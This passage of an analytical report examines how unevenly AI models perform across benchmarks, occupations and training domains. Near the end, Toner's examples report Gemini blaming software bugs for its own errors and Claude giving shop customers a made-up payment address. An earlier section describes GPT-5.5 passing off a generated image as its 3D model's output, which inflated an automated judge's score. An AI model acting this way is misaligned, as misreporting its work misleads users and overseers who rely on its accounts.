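An apparent specialism can be unstable, as results in robotics show. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, while GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%. Then GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 79 to 75 on Artificial Analysis' robotics test. Either OpenAI closed a large gap in one release or the two tests measure different skills.

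### Evidence for a shared shape

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models differ more in their overall level of capability than in their relative strengths and weaknesses. The researchers tested three models from Google and three from OpenAI on nearly 20,000 questions from existing benchmarks. Two language models rated how much each question demanded of capabilities such as planning and language. The researchers grouped these capabilities into eight broader ones, then estimated each model's level in each of the eight from which questions it got right.

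The researchers first tried the method on 20 simulated systems whose profiles they had chosen. The estimated profile shapes had a correlation of 0.92 with the true ones. Overall levels were harder to recover, because raising every capability by the same amount has the same effect as making every question easier. The correlation for levels was 0.98 when the systems shared one baseline for question difficulty, but only 0.12 when each had its own.

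All six real models were strongest in factual knowledge, social understanding and language. They were weakest in planning, reasoning about actions and keeping track of objects. Overall, two newer Gemini models were well ahead of the other four.

But the shared peaks and dips may come from the rating scales, which, like ADeLe's, may not be equally strict across capabilities. If the scale for tracking objects is stricter than the scale for language, every developer's models will look weak at tracking objects.

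Comparing each model with the average of the six avoids this problem, and the shapes are then less alike. Gemini 3.1 Pro is 0.7 units above average overall but 2.3 above in planning. The next-best model at planning, Gemini 3 Flash, is only 0.4 above average, so the gap is between two of Google's own models and isn't evidence that Google specialises in planning. The study included no Claude models and only small or old OpenAI models, so it can't confirm or rule out "Claudiness".

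### Shared mistakes

Models from different developers also make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. With four options, random choices among the wrong answers would match a third of the time. Two models matched more often if they were accurate, came from the same developer or shared a base architecture. The paper concludes that models' errors are converging as their performance improves.

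This measure doesn't show how often two models fail the same questions. Suppose one model misses questions 1 to 10 and another misses questions 10 to 19. If both give the same wrong answer to question 10, their agreement is 100%, even though that is the only question they both missed.

Models can also agree because a question is faulty. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On 160 of the questions, all 37 models were wrong. If they had chosen wrong answers at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most common one. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 chose the same wrong answer. Flaws in the test caused some of this agreement.

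Such flaws account for a larger share of strong models' recorded errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, and a weak and a strong model both give the right answer to all 20. Those questions make up 6% of the weak model's recorded errors if it misses 300 of the others, but half of the strong model's if it misses only 20. Two strong models could therefore seem to share many errors because both gave the right answer to the faulty questions.

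### How to measure specialisation over time

Finding out whether developers are specialising requires comparing the shapes of their models' profiles year by year. Epoch's second component combines several years into one result, and Prunty and colleagues compared only six models.

A simple measure would start by subtracting each model's average from its scores, which leaves only the shape of its profile. The distance between two models' shapes is then:

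d = √( (1/N) × Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² )

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two models' scores on test i after the subtraction, and N is the number of tests. Models A and B from the start of this section are 33 points apart, and A and C are 0 points apart. The calculation doesn't need human scores, because both models take the same tests. If scores are in logits and all the tests have the same slope, a test's difficulty cancels out completely.

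Random errors would keep the distance above zero even for identical models. With ten tests, it would typically be about 1.3 times the standard deviation of the error in each score. The distance between two models from the same developer is therefore a useful baseline. It would be good evidence of specialisation if the distance between rival models released at about the same time grew each year while the distance within each developer's range stayed the same.

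Epoch's domain-specific indices are unsuitable for the early part of such a series. Epoch scales them in a way that always makes the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 zero, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet is among the models with the most "Claudiness" and GPT-5 is among those with the least. Researchers would instead need to use the original scores, and only from benchmarks that both models took and neither had saturated.

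### Choosing between models

Someone who can switch between models can use the best one for each domain. With models A and B, the best scores are 80, 60 and 80, so the gap between the strongest and weakest domains is 20 points, compared with 40 for either model alone. Adding model C to model A wouldn't help, because C scores lower than A in every domain.

This pooled frontier is usually smoother than the strongest models' own profiles. Its lowest score is at least as high as the lowest score of the model that sets its highest, so the gap between its highest and lowest scores can't be larger than that model's. But a weaker model can be smoother than the frontier. If a model scored 50 in every domain, combining it with model A would give 80, 60 and 50, which is less even than the weaker model alone.

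The benefit of switching models depends on which one someone already uses. In the November results above, switching would give a Claude user 2.5 more points on AutomationBench and nothing on the other two tests. A GPT-6 Astra user would gain 4 to 13 points on each of the three. If one model led in every domain, as happens in some industry indices, switching would never help its users.

Pooling also can't remove a weakness that all models share. In spring 2026, a Claude user who switched to GPT-5.4 to read clocks would have got much better results, but still far worse than a person's. Users also have to know which model is better at each task, which is hard to tell when benchmark versions differ.

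Specialisation could make AI capabilities appear to converge when measured by the best score in each subject, even as individual models became more jagged. Suppose two developers' models both score 60 in mathematics and 50 in programming. A year later, one scores 90 in mathematics and 60 in programming, and the other scores 60 in mathematics and 90 in programming. The gap within each model has grown from 10 points to 30, but the gap between the best scores in the two subjects has fallen from 10 points to zero.

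## How uneven is AI performance across occupations?

AI models have fairly similar success rates on the written parts of different jobs, but their success rates vary far more between kinds of work. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 71% of one set of office assignments but only 2.5% of a set of freelance projects.

Paid work provides a common measure for comparing AI performance across occupations, which exam questions do not. Researchers give a model an assignment that a professional has already done, such as a legal memo, a sales quote or a floor plan, and experts judge whether the model's work is at least as good. The researchers then report the share of assignments on which the model wins or ties.

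Equal shares of successful comparisons in two occupations don't always mean equal ability. Slightly worse work loses nearly every comparison in an occupation where all competent work looks much the same, but it might lose only a little more than half where professionals' work varies a lot. Counting ties as successes also raises the point of parity above 50%. If a model and a professional are equally good and 14% of comparisons are ties, the model wins or ties 57% of the time.

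### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of this kind. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, the researchers chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation counted as mostly digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital, using the task lists in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's job database. Workers in the 44 occupations earn a total of $3 trillion a year.

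Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. The tasks take a person about seven hours on average. In one task described in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), an account manager uses a price spreadsheet to prepare a quote for medical equipment. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm combines two field reports into a report on an insurance claim.

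Other professionals from the same occupations graded 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, without being told which work came from a model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The graders could sometimes guess the source because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's models improved from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5. The strongest models came close to parity in government, retail and wholesale trade, but every model did badly in some other sectors. Results also varied by occupation, with several models near parity in some and all models scoring low in others.

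Five tasks per occupation are too few to reliably measure the gap between the best and worst occupations. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, which gives each model 45 judgments per occupation. If a model's true rate were 50% in all 44 occupations and the judgments were independent, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 33 percentage points between the highest and lowest occupations. The gap due to chance would actually be larger, because the 45 judgments cover only five tasks and so aren't independent.

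By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, according to Brand and Burnham. This average doesn't show whether the gap between occupations had changed. Measuring that would require human grades from both periods on many more than five tasks per occupation.

Some of the unevenness also comes from file formats rather than professional skill. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues prompted it to convert its work to images and inspect them, which removed the squares and raised its win rate by 5 points. A model could therefore appear weak in an occupation that uses PDFs or slides even if it understood the work well.

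### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested models on whole freelance projects. They bought the client briefs, input files and finished products of past projects from freelancers, mostly on the platform Upwork. The 240 projects cover 23 categories of work, such as architecture, product design, game development and audio production, and took the freelancers a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours.

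Three evaluators judged each result. A project counted as automated if most of them thought a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or six of 240. GPT-5 managed 1.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. The successes included creating sound effects for a retro video game, separating vocals from music, designing logos and writing reports. Many failures were basic. About 18% of the results had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, including videos that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes.

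The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of careful judgment than it seems, because almost every project failed and most of the agreements were rejections. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time.

Scores had risen sharply by mid-2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The previous record was 4.2%, set by Claude Opus 4.6.

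Better test conditions account for some of this rise. The first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software, while the newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised drafts until they improved. But Claude Opus 4.5 already had a longer time limit and better software, and it scored only about 4%. The comparison between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is also imperfect, because Fable 5 costs more to run and had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50.

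Cheaper grading would make it easier to track these scores, but AI judges aren't yet accurate enough. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an automated judge to match human verdicts on older AI models, then tried it on two newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom that was supposed to come from a 3D model. The 3D model was crude and untextured, which a judge could see only by opening the file.

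### Why the same models score so differently

Brand and Burnham compare the two benchmarks with APEX-Agents, a set of tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of work | Mostly research and writing | Banking, consulting and law | Mostly visual and multimedia |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
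| Files provided | Only what the task needs | Many irrelevant files | Only what the task needs |
| Who grades | Human experts | An AI with a checklist | Human evaluators |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

The length of the work doesn't explain the order, because the shortest tasks have the middle score. Within the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety also found that models did about as well, or slightly better, on projects that took people longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music.

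That result also counts against the idea that GPT-5.2 scores lower on the Remote Labor Index than on GDPval because the projects have more steps. If that were the reason, longer projects should fail more often, assuming they have more parts, but they don't fail more often. The number of steps could otherwise explain the gap, because a model that did each part of a ten-part project acceptably 71% of the time, which is GPT-5.2's score on GDPval, would get all ten right in only 3% of projects, which is close to its score on the Remote Labor Index.

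Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* emphasises that GDPval's instructions are detailed, while freelance clients leave a lot unsaid. GPT-5 did perform worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut their prompts to 42% of the original length, and it struggled to work out the missing context. However, reviewers of the freelance projects checked that each brief and its files contained enough information to do the work, so missing information is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

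The type of work is a better explanation. Models were generally weaker with images, video and 3D files than with text, and Mazeika and colleagues found that agents often couldn't check and correct their own visual work. The selection of projects made the contrast larger, because projects had to be easy to evaluate in a web viewer. This excluded back-end programming, where models might have done well.

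The gap between office assignments and freelance projects is therefore a form of jaggedness, and it seems to have grown between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5 scored 39.0% on office assignments and 1.7% on freelance projects, while GPT-5.2 scored 71% and 2.5%. The gap grew from 37 to 69 percentage points, or from 3.6 to 4.6 logits. The increase in logits is uncertain because the freelance scores represent only four successful projects for GPT-5 and six for GPT-5.2. Fable 5 scored much higher on freelance projects, which might have narrowed the gap, but confirming this would require a comparable GDPval score.

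Progress since February 2026 on APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index also looks more similar in logits than in percentage points. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists 75.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 on APEX-Agents, about 45 points above February's record, while the record on the Remote Labor Index rose by only 12 points. In logits, the gains are 2.0 on APEX-Agents and 1.5 on the Remote Labor Index, where the gain took less time. Even the logit comparison is rough, because APEX-Agents changed to a new version in between.

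### One leader in every industry

In July 2026, Artificial Analysis released indices for six fields: finance and accounting, law, healthcare, strategy and operations, engineering, and economics. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*, Artificial Analysis used O\*NET's job tasks to identify the skills each field needs. It then chose benchmarks for those skills and weighted them by how often each skill is used.

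Claude Fable 5 came first in all six and in the company's existing indices for coding and agentic work. Opus 4.8 was second in six of the eight, and GPT-5.5 was second in the other two. The order below second place varied more by field.

The indices compare models only with one another, so Fable 5 could still perform much better relative to professionals in some fields than in others. Its lead in every field is consistent with Prunty and colleagues' finding that models differ more in overall capability than in their pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

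The indices also overlap, which makes it more likely that one model will lead all of them. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indices* lists long-context work under finance, law and economics, quantitative reasoning under engineering and economics, and avoiding hallucinations under law and healthcare. A model that is unusually good at one of these skills therefore scores higher in more than one field.

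### Do gains arrive everywhere at once?

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI improves at many job tasks together or masters a few at a time. In a "crashing wave", models would go from failing to succeeding at tasks within a narrow range of lengths, then do the same with longer tasks. In a "rising tide", their success rates would increase on short and long tasks alike.

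The MIT FutureTech team used GPT-4 to select O\*NET tasks on which AI could save at least 10% of the time. It collected about 12,000 examples of more than 6,000 tasks and gave each example to five of 41 models. People with experience of the work rated the answers from 1 to 9, producing over 60,000 evaluations. A rating of 7 meant a manager would accept the answer without edits, 8 meant it matched the quality of an average worker's answer, and 9 meant it was better.

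Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% at least 8, and 27% scored 9. Success fell only slightly as tasks got longer. Making a task ten times longer lowered the expected success rate from 60% to about 53%. It would fall to about 34% with the much steeper slope that the team calculated from METR's software and research tasks. Errors in estimating task length could explain this difference only if the estimates were typically off by a factor of 5.5.

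The best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks and, with a few exceptions, across job families, so the gaps between job families seem to have stayed about the same.

The implied time horizon doubled every 2.7 months, faster than in software. But success depends so little on task length that raising the success rate by only about 2 percentage points doubles the horizon. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the success rate itself, which rose by 8 to 10 points a year.

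Average performance can rise smoothly even when performance on individual tasks changes abruptly. Suppose each of 100 tasks goes from certain failure to certain success overnight, but on a different date. The average would rise steadily, and if the dates were unrelated to task length, short and long tasks would improve together. The study has at most two examples of each task, which is too few to rule this out. It does show that task length is a poor guide to which text tasks AI will master next.

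Conversely, a sudden jump in a score can hide gradual improvement. On the Remote Labor Index, work that is nearly good enough counts the same as an empty file. The Center for AI Safety shows a ring design, an animated advertisement and a floor plan by Fable 5 that are better than earlier models' attempts, but a client would still reject all three. A slightly better model could succeed on all three at once.

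### What the tests leave out

The MIT study's results by job family include some surprises:

| Job family | Answers usable without edits | Average length of task |
|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours |
| Construction and extraction | 68.4% | 12.1 hours |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | 13.7 hours |
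| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |

The standard deviation across the 22 job families is only 5.5 points. Repair work ranks first, while computing, usually one of AI's strengths, ranks near the bottom. This is because the study covers only the parts of each job that a language model might help with. For a repairer that could mean writing up an inspection, while for a programmer it includes much of the job's hardest work. Models also had to answer in 700 words or fewer, which may have hurt them more on large technical tasks.

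Counting the whole job, rather than only its written tasks, could reverse the order. Suppose written tasks take up 10% of a repairer's time and 90% of a financial analyst's, and AI can do nothing else in either job. Using the success rates above, AI could do about 7% of the repairer's work and 50% of the analyst's. The analyst's figure would be 43 points higher than the repairer's, instead of 13 points lower.

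The other two benchmarks leave out similar kinds of work. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded manual work, tasks that require communication with other people, and tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge or proprietary software. Mazeika and colleagues excluded teamwork and jobs such as tutoring that require freelancers to interact with clients. These exclusions probably make AI performance look more even across occupations than it is, because they remove many of the tasks where AI is weakest.

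Even on digital work, good results on self-contained assignments don't show that a model could replace an employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, not even the two with the highest ECI scores, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

Win rates also have a ceiling, which on GDPval may be well below 100%. Human graders agreed with one another on 71% of comparisons. If there were only two possible verdicts and graders made random mistakes, each grader would be wrong about 18% of the time, so a model that was better on every task would score about 82%, and one that was worse on every task would score about 18%. GPT-4o scored only 12.5%, which suggests that graders make fewer mistakes when the difference in quality is large, so the true ceiling is probably higher than 82%. But as a model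 nears the ceiling in its best occupations, its weaker ones will appear to catch up.

Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the human work with work from increasingly strong models, so that there is always room to improve. The scores would still show which model is better, but they would no longer show how close models are to human level in each occupation.

### Tasks, workers or wages

Summarizing AI performance across occupations requires deciding how much weight to give each one. Suppose there are 9 million clerks who earn $40,000 a year and 1 million lawyers who earn $240,000. AI at first succeeds at 90% of the clerks' tasks and 50% of the lawyers' tasks, then improves to 70% on the lawyers' tasks.

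| Weighting | Average at first | Standard deviation at first | Average after the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each occupation equally | 70% | 20 points | 80% |
| By number of workers | 86% | 12 points | 88% |
| By total wages | 74% | 20 points | 82% |

The same improvement adds 10, 2 or 8 points, depending on the weighting. Weighting by workers helps estimate how many people AI might affect, and weighting by wages helps estimate the value of the work. For comparing how a model's abilities vary across occupations, equal weights have the advantage that a change in employment or pay can't alter the result.

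GDPval uses wages to choose occupations but includes the same number of tasks for each one. The Remote Labor Index's automation rate gives a cheap project the same weight as one that cost over $10,000. Mazeika and colleagues also added up the value of the projects each agent completed. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but only 1.2% of the total value, because the projects it completed were cheaper than average. Grok 4 completed five projects worth a total of $858, and GPT-5 completed four worth $1,180, so Grok 4 ranks higher by number of projects and GPT-5 ranks higher by value.

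## Does training in one domain improve the others?

Training a language model on mathematics often makes it better at programming and science too. Other abilities tend to improve less, and in some experiments they get worse.

### Deep and contingent

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, but that doesn't show that improving one ability improves the rest. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would both produce this correlation. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes different work. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve them all.

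Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 in mathematics and 35, 55 and 75 in law. The scores are perfectly correlated whether the link between the domains is deep or contingent. To tell which it is, we would need the second model's developer to add training in mathematics alone and raise that score to 80. The law score would rise to 75 if the link is deep and stay at 55 if it is contingent. Benchmark tables almost never include such a case, because developers work on many domains at once and rarely publish what they trained on.

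Training in one domain has improved others in some AI systems but not in all. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict text, yet they overtook specialised systems on many language tasks.

Burnham sees Claude's unusual mix of strengths as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had focused on agentic programming and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Claude's mathematics later improved a great deal, but this fits either world, since its programming skill may eventually have carried over or Anthropic may have started investing in mathematics. Burnham also points to developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, but he notes that they might buy it even if training transferred well.

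### Training on mathematics alone

Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model in one domain and testing it in others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on mathematics only. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct final answer, and another to imitate a larger model's worked solutions.

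| Score | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7% | 53.8% | 49.8% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| Healthcare exam (HeadQA) | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.8% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

Reinforcement learning improved scores on every test, though only slightly on the last two. Imitation raised mathematics scores almost as much but sharply lowered those for programming and instruction-following. Transfer therefore depends on the training method as well as the subject.

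Training on mathematics problems raised a base model's score on a planning test from 10.7% to 65.4% with reinforcement learning and to 68.6% with imitation. Part of that increase could come from the model learning to answer in the form that tests require, which base models have had little practice doing, so some of the gains may be smaller than they look.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found much less transfer in *Breaking Barriers*. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already wrote out its reasoning, and used reinforcement learning to train separate copies on 40,000 problems each. Mathematics training raised accuracy on mathematics tests by 3.1 points and lowered it on all other tests by 1.8 points. Programming scores improved, so the loss came from the tests covering medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. Repeating the mathematics training on a different model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct,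 raised its accuracy by 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere.

One of their results fits neither world. The copy trained on knowledge-heavy subjects improved at mathematics but got worse at knowledge-heavy tests. Even in the contingent world, a model should improve in the domain it was trained on, so the training data may have been a poor match for the tests.

Hu and colleagues also compared 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, the models gained 2.9 points in the domains they had trained on and lost 3.2 points in other domains. Twelve got worse outside their training domains, but three models that each lost more than 23 points account for the whole average loss. The other 15 gained an average of 1.3 points outside their training domains.

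Training on mathematics seems to improve programming more reliably than the reverse. Hu and colleagues found this in their single-domain models, and *ROSS* (2026) reports similar results for a newer, 35-billion-parameter model. Supervised retraining on the model's own attempts at mathematics problems improved every programming and instruction-following score. Retraining on programming lowered one mathematics score by 1.8 points and raised two others by 1.6 and 2.7 points.

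### New abilities or better habits?

A model can also improve at mathematics without training on it. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 prompts each. For mathematics and questions from many subjects, a program or a small model checked each answer against the correct one. For open-ended chat, a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer, scored each response without a reference answer.

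| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Open-ended chat (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 43.4% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | 79.8% | 82.9% | 43.4% | 29.9% |
| Many subjects | 77.6% | 84.2% | 38.9% | 35.1% |
| Chat | 79.2% | 82.3% | 49.0% | 61.2% |

Chat training improved the model's mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did. The model had probably acquired the ability in pretraining, and several kinds of reinforcement learning made it use that ability better. The 5,000 chat prompts are unlikely to have taught it much mathematics, and most of the gain in mathematics and programming was already there with 1,000. If so, the result is weaker support for the deep world than it appears, because it doesn't show that learning something new in one domain improves a model's ability in another.

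The training on many subjects lowered the science score by 4.5 points, although most of the training questions were about science and technology. The drop amounts to only nine of the test's 198 questions, so it may be due to chance.

Habits can transfer too. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files and other tools. The model first imitated a stronger model's successful attempts, then practised by reinforcement learning. Its success rate on similar office tasks rose from 10.0% to 27.5%. None of the training tasks involved software engineering, but its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing and extending real software, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%, or about 42 more of the 731 tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2, which tests command-line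 work, its score rose from 44.9% to 47.7%.

The model also ran a formal test of its code in 73% of SWE-Bench Pro attempts, up from 38%, and added an average of 112 lines instead of 416. Checking the result is useful in both office work and programming, so this kind of transfer doesn't require a single underlying ability. Mehta and colleagues, who work for the data company Surge AI, trained the model only once, and it may have learned its better habits from the stronger model rather than from office work.

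Some domains benefit little from training in others. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that a model trained on logic problems reached about 97% on a logic test, while models trained on other subjects mostly levelled off at around 30%. The paper suggests that pretraining included too little of this kind of material. If that is right, gains from reinforcement learning spread more easily to abilities that pretraining has already developed than to those it neglected.

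### What a computer can check

Karpathy thinks models improve fastest where a program can check their answers, a view that depends on this limited transfer. In a post reproduced by the website MarketNews, he argues that other abilities have to come from generalisation, which he hopes will occur, or from weaker methods such as imitation. He expects slower progress in creative and strategic work, and in tasks that combine knowledge of the world with context and common sense.

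Checkability doesn't explain all the gaps, however. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach illustrates Karpathy's view with models that are brilliant at programming but give bad advice about walking to a car wash, yet the car wash question has a clear right answer. Reading a clock does too, and a program could easily draw millions of clocks and grade every answer.

A second factor fits these cases better. In a 2026 talk summarized by MarketNews, Karpathy calls it "training attention", presumably meaning how much effort developers put into a domain. Clock reading is easy to check, but developers have had little reason to train for it. An anonymous set of notes, also titled *Jagged Intelligence*, attributes a similar story about chess to Karpathy. In that story, GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5, and much of the improvement came from chess data that someone at OpenAI had added, though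 it looked like a benefit of scale. If the story is accurate, the gain was contingent, even though it seemed to belong to the deep world.

Developers are also becoming able to reward more kinds of tasks. Yin and colleagues trained a model on chat without using correct answers, which raised its chat score from 4.3% to 61.2%. Another AI model judged that test, so the gain may partly reflect qualities that AI judges score highly.

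### Will general improvement fill the gaps?

Toner argues that jaggedness may persist because domains differ in more than how easily results can be checked. Some work depends on context that is hard to put into a prompt. In other settings, such as military ones, opponents try to trick the model. Physical work needs a body, and some office work needs long-term, trusting relationships with many people.

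Her examples are failures by otherwise impressive models. Models that correctly answered about half of GPQA's graduate-level questions struggled to tell whether two lines crossed once or twice. In an online experiment called AI Village, Gemini sold merchandise but blamed software bugs for its misplaced clicks. When Anthropic let Claude run a small shop, it passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15 and sometimes gave customers a made-up payment address.

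Those models date from 2024 and 2025, so the examples show that strange weaknesses existed, not that they last. Clock reading is more informative because researchers have measured it repeatedly. The best score rose quickly but remained far below people's, so a weakness can shrink without disappearing. Toner's point about context doesn't depend on old failures, because however well a model reasons, it can't identify which of a university's guidance documents are out of date without that information.

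She also describes the opposing view, that continued progress will remove the gaps. Some people expect "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that can do everything a remote employee does. Aschenbrenner's chart reflects this view too, but its labels presuppose the evenness it is supposed to predict. GPT-4 resembles a smart high-schooler in exams, but Hendrycks's team gave it zero for on-the-spot reasoning and for storing long-term memories, both of which a high-schooler needs to get through a school year.

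A stronger version of this view is that AI will automate AI research and then fix its own weaknesses. This could happen even in the contingent world. Each ability would still take effort to train, but automated researchers could reduce that effort for all abilities by building training tasks and graders much faster than people can. Progress would be slower where feedback is slow, as in business strategy, where a plan may take years to succeed or fail however many researchers are working on the problem.

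Capability profiles could stay jagged in the deep world, because one ability could lift every score while leaving clock reading just as far behind mathematics. They could converge in the contingent world if developers spent most on the weakest domains.

### A theory of uneven updates

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, offer a mathematical version of the idea that abilities compete for training. Each training step adjusts a model's parameters slightly to reduce its errors. They define ability i's share of a step as:

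Eᵢ = |∇Cᵢ · g| / Σⱼ |∇Cⱼ · g|

Here Cᵢ is the model's level of ability i, ∇Cᵢ is the direction of parameter change that improves it fastest, and g is the gradient that determines the step. If a step improves mathematics by 3 units and clock reading by 1, their shares are 75% and 25%. The shares always add up to 100%, so with a fixed amount of training, a larger share for one ability leaves less for the rest. Abilities can also be coupled, so that training one helps another if their directions of improvement are similar and harms it if they are opposed.

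According to the main theorem, uneven shares lead to uneven gains. The theorem assumes that no ability under study gets worse during training, which excludes the losses that Hu and colleagues found. It also seems to require that every ability gain equally from the same amount of updating. Otherwise, one ability could receive twice as much updating as another, gain half as much from each unit, and improve by the same amount. With that assumption, the theorem is almost true by definition, because the shares already measure how much each step improves each ability.

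Shu and Wei also measure jaggedness by the spread of gains rather than the spread of scores. If a model stays at 80 in mathematics and rises from 20 to 60 in clock reading, its gains are very uneven, even though the gap between the two scores has shrunk from 60 points to 20.

They report no experiments. One of their predictions is that uneven updates early in training will forecast later jaggedness better than model size does.

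*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) compared the directions in which training on different domains pushes a model, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). Nearly all pairs scored within 0.15 of zero, which suggests that domains barely help one another. Mathematics and programming had negative scores with almost every other domain, and their most negative score was with each other. That is hard to reconcile with Yin and colleagues' result, where mathematics training raised the programming score by 24 points. The paper's explanation is that its base models were already so good at both that further training only sharpened existing skills. The results come from a single run of each configuration.

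### A test in a neglected domain

Burnham suggests testing models on something unusual that they haven't been trained for, then checking how closely the scores track general capability. In the deep world, they should track it about as closely as scores on familiar benchmarks do. In the contingent world, newer models should do only slightly better than older ones until developers begin to train for the test. Some improvement is likely before that because broader pretraining may cover a little of the domain.

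The deep world doesn't require a perfect correlation between tests. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik et al., 2026) found a correlation of only 0.76 between two closely related tests, of general and scientific creativity. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. With 30 models, a correlation of 0.3 on the new test would be about two and a half standard errors below 0.68, enough to count as evidence for the contingent world.

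Outsiders can't easily identify a neglected domain, because they don't know what developers trained on. Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* raises the same problem for any test of transfer. Researchers could ask developers to search their training data, or start with open models whose data is public. They should also choose the domain before any model has attempted it, perhaps by drawing at random from a list of job tasks. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't qualify, because its designers looked for tasks that models fail.

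The questions should range from very easy to very hard, because if every model scored zero, the results would look contingent under either hypothesis. Human scores on the same questions would show how far behind the models are. A second test with the same format but a familiar subject would show whether models were struggling with the format. Testing a commercial model means sending the questions to its developer, so researchers would also need developers to agree not to keep them.

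Correlations would leave some doubt about causes, but an experiment could reduce it. Researchers could build tests for several pairs of neglected domains, then publicise only one domain from each pair, chosen at random. If the unpublicised domains improved just as fast over the next year, general progress would be the likely cause. If only the publicised ones improved, the gains would depend on developers working on each domain specifically.

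## How can progress in a lagging domain be forecast?

Forecasters can assume that a lagging domain will follow AI's general ability, extrapolate the domain's own trend, or look for a single step that holds back the rest of the work. These approaches can produce very different forecasts for the same domain, and only the first has been tested much on later data.

### Extrapolating general ability

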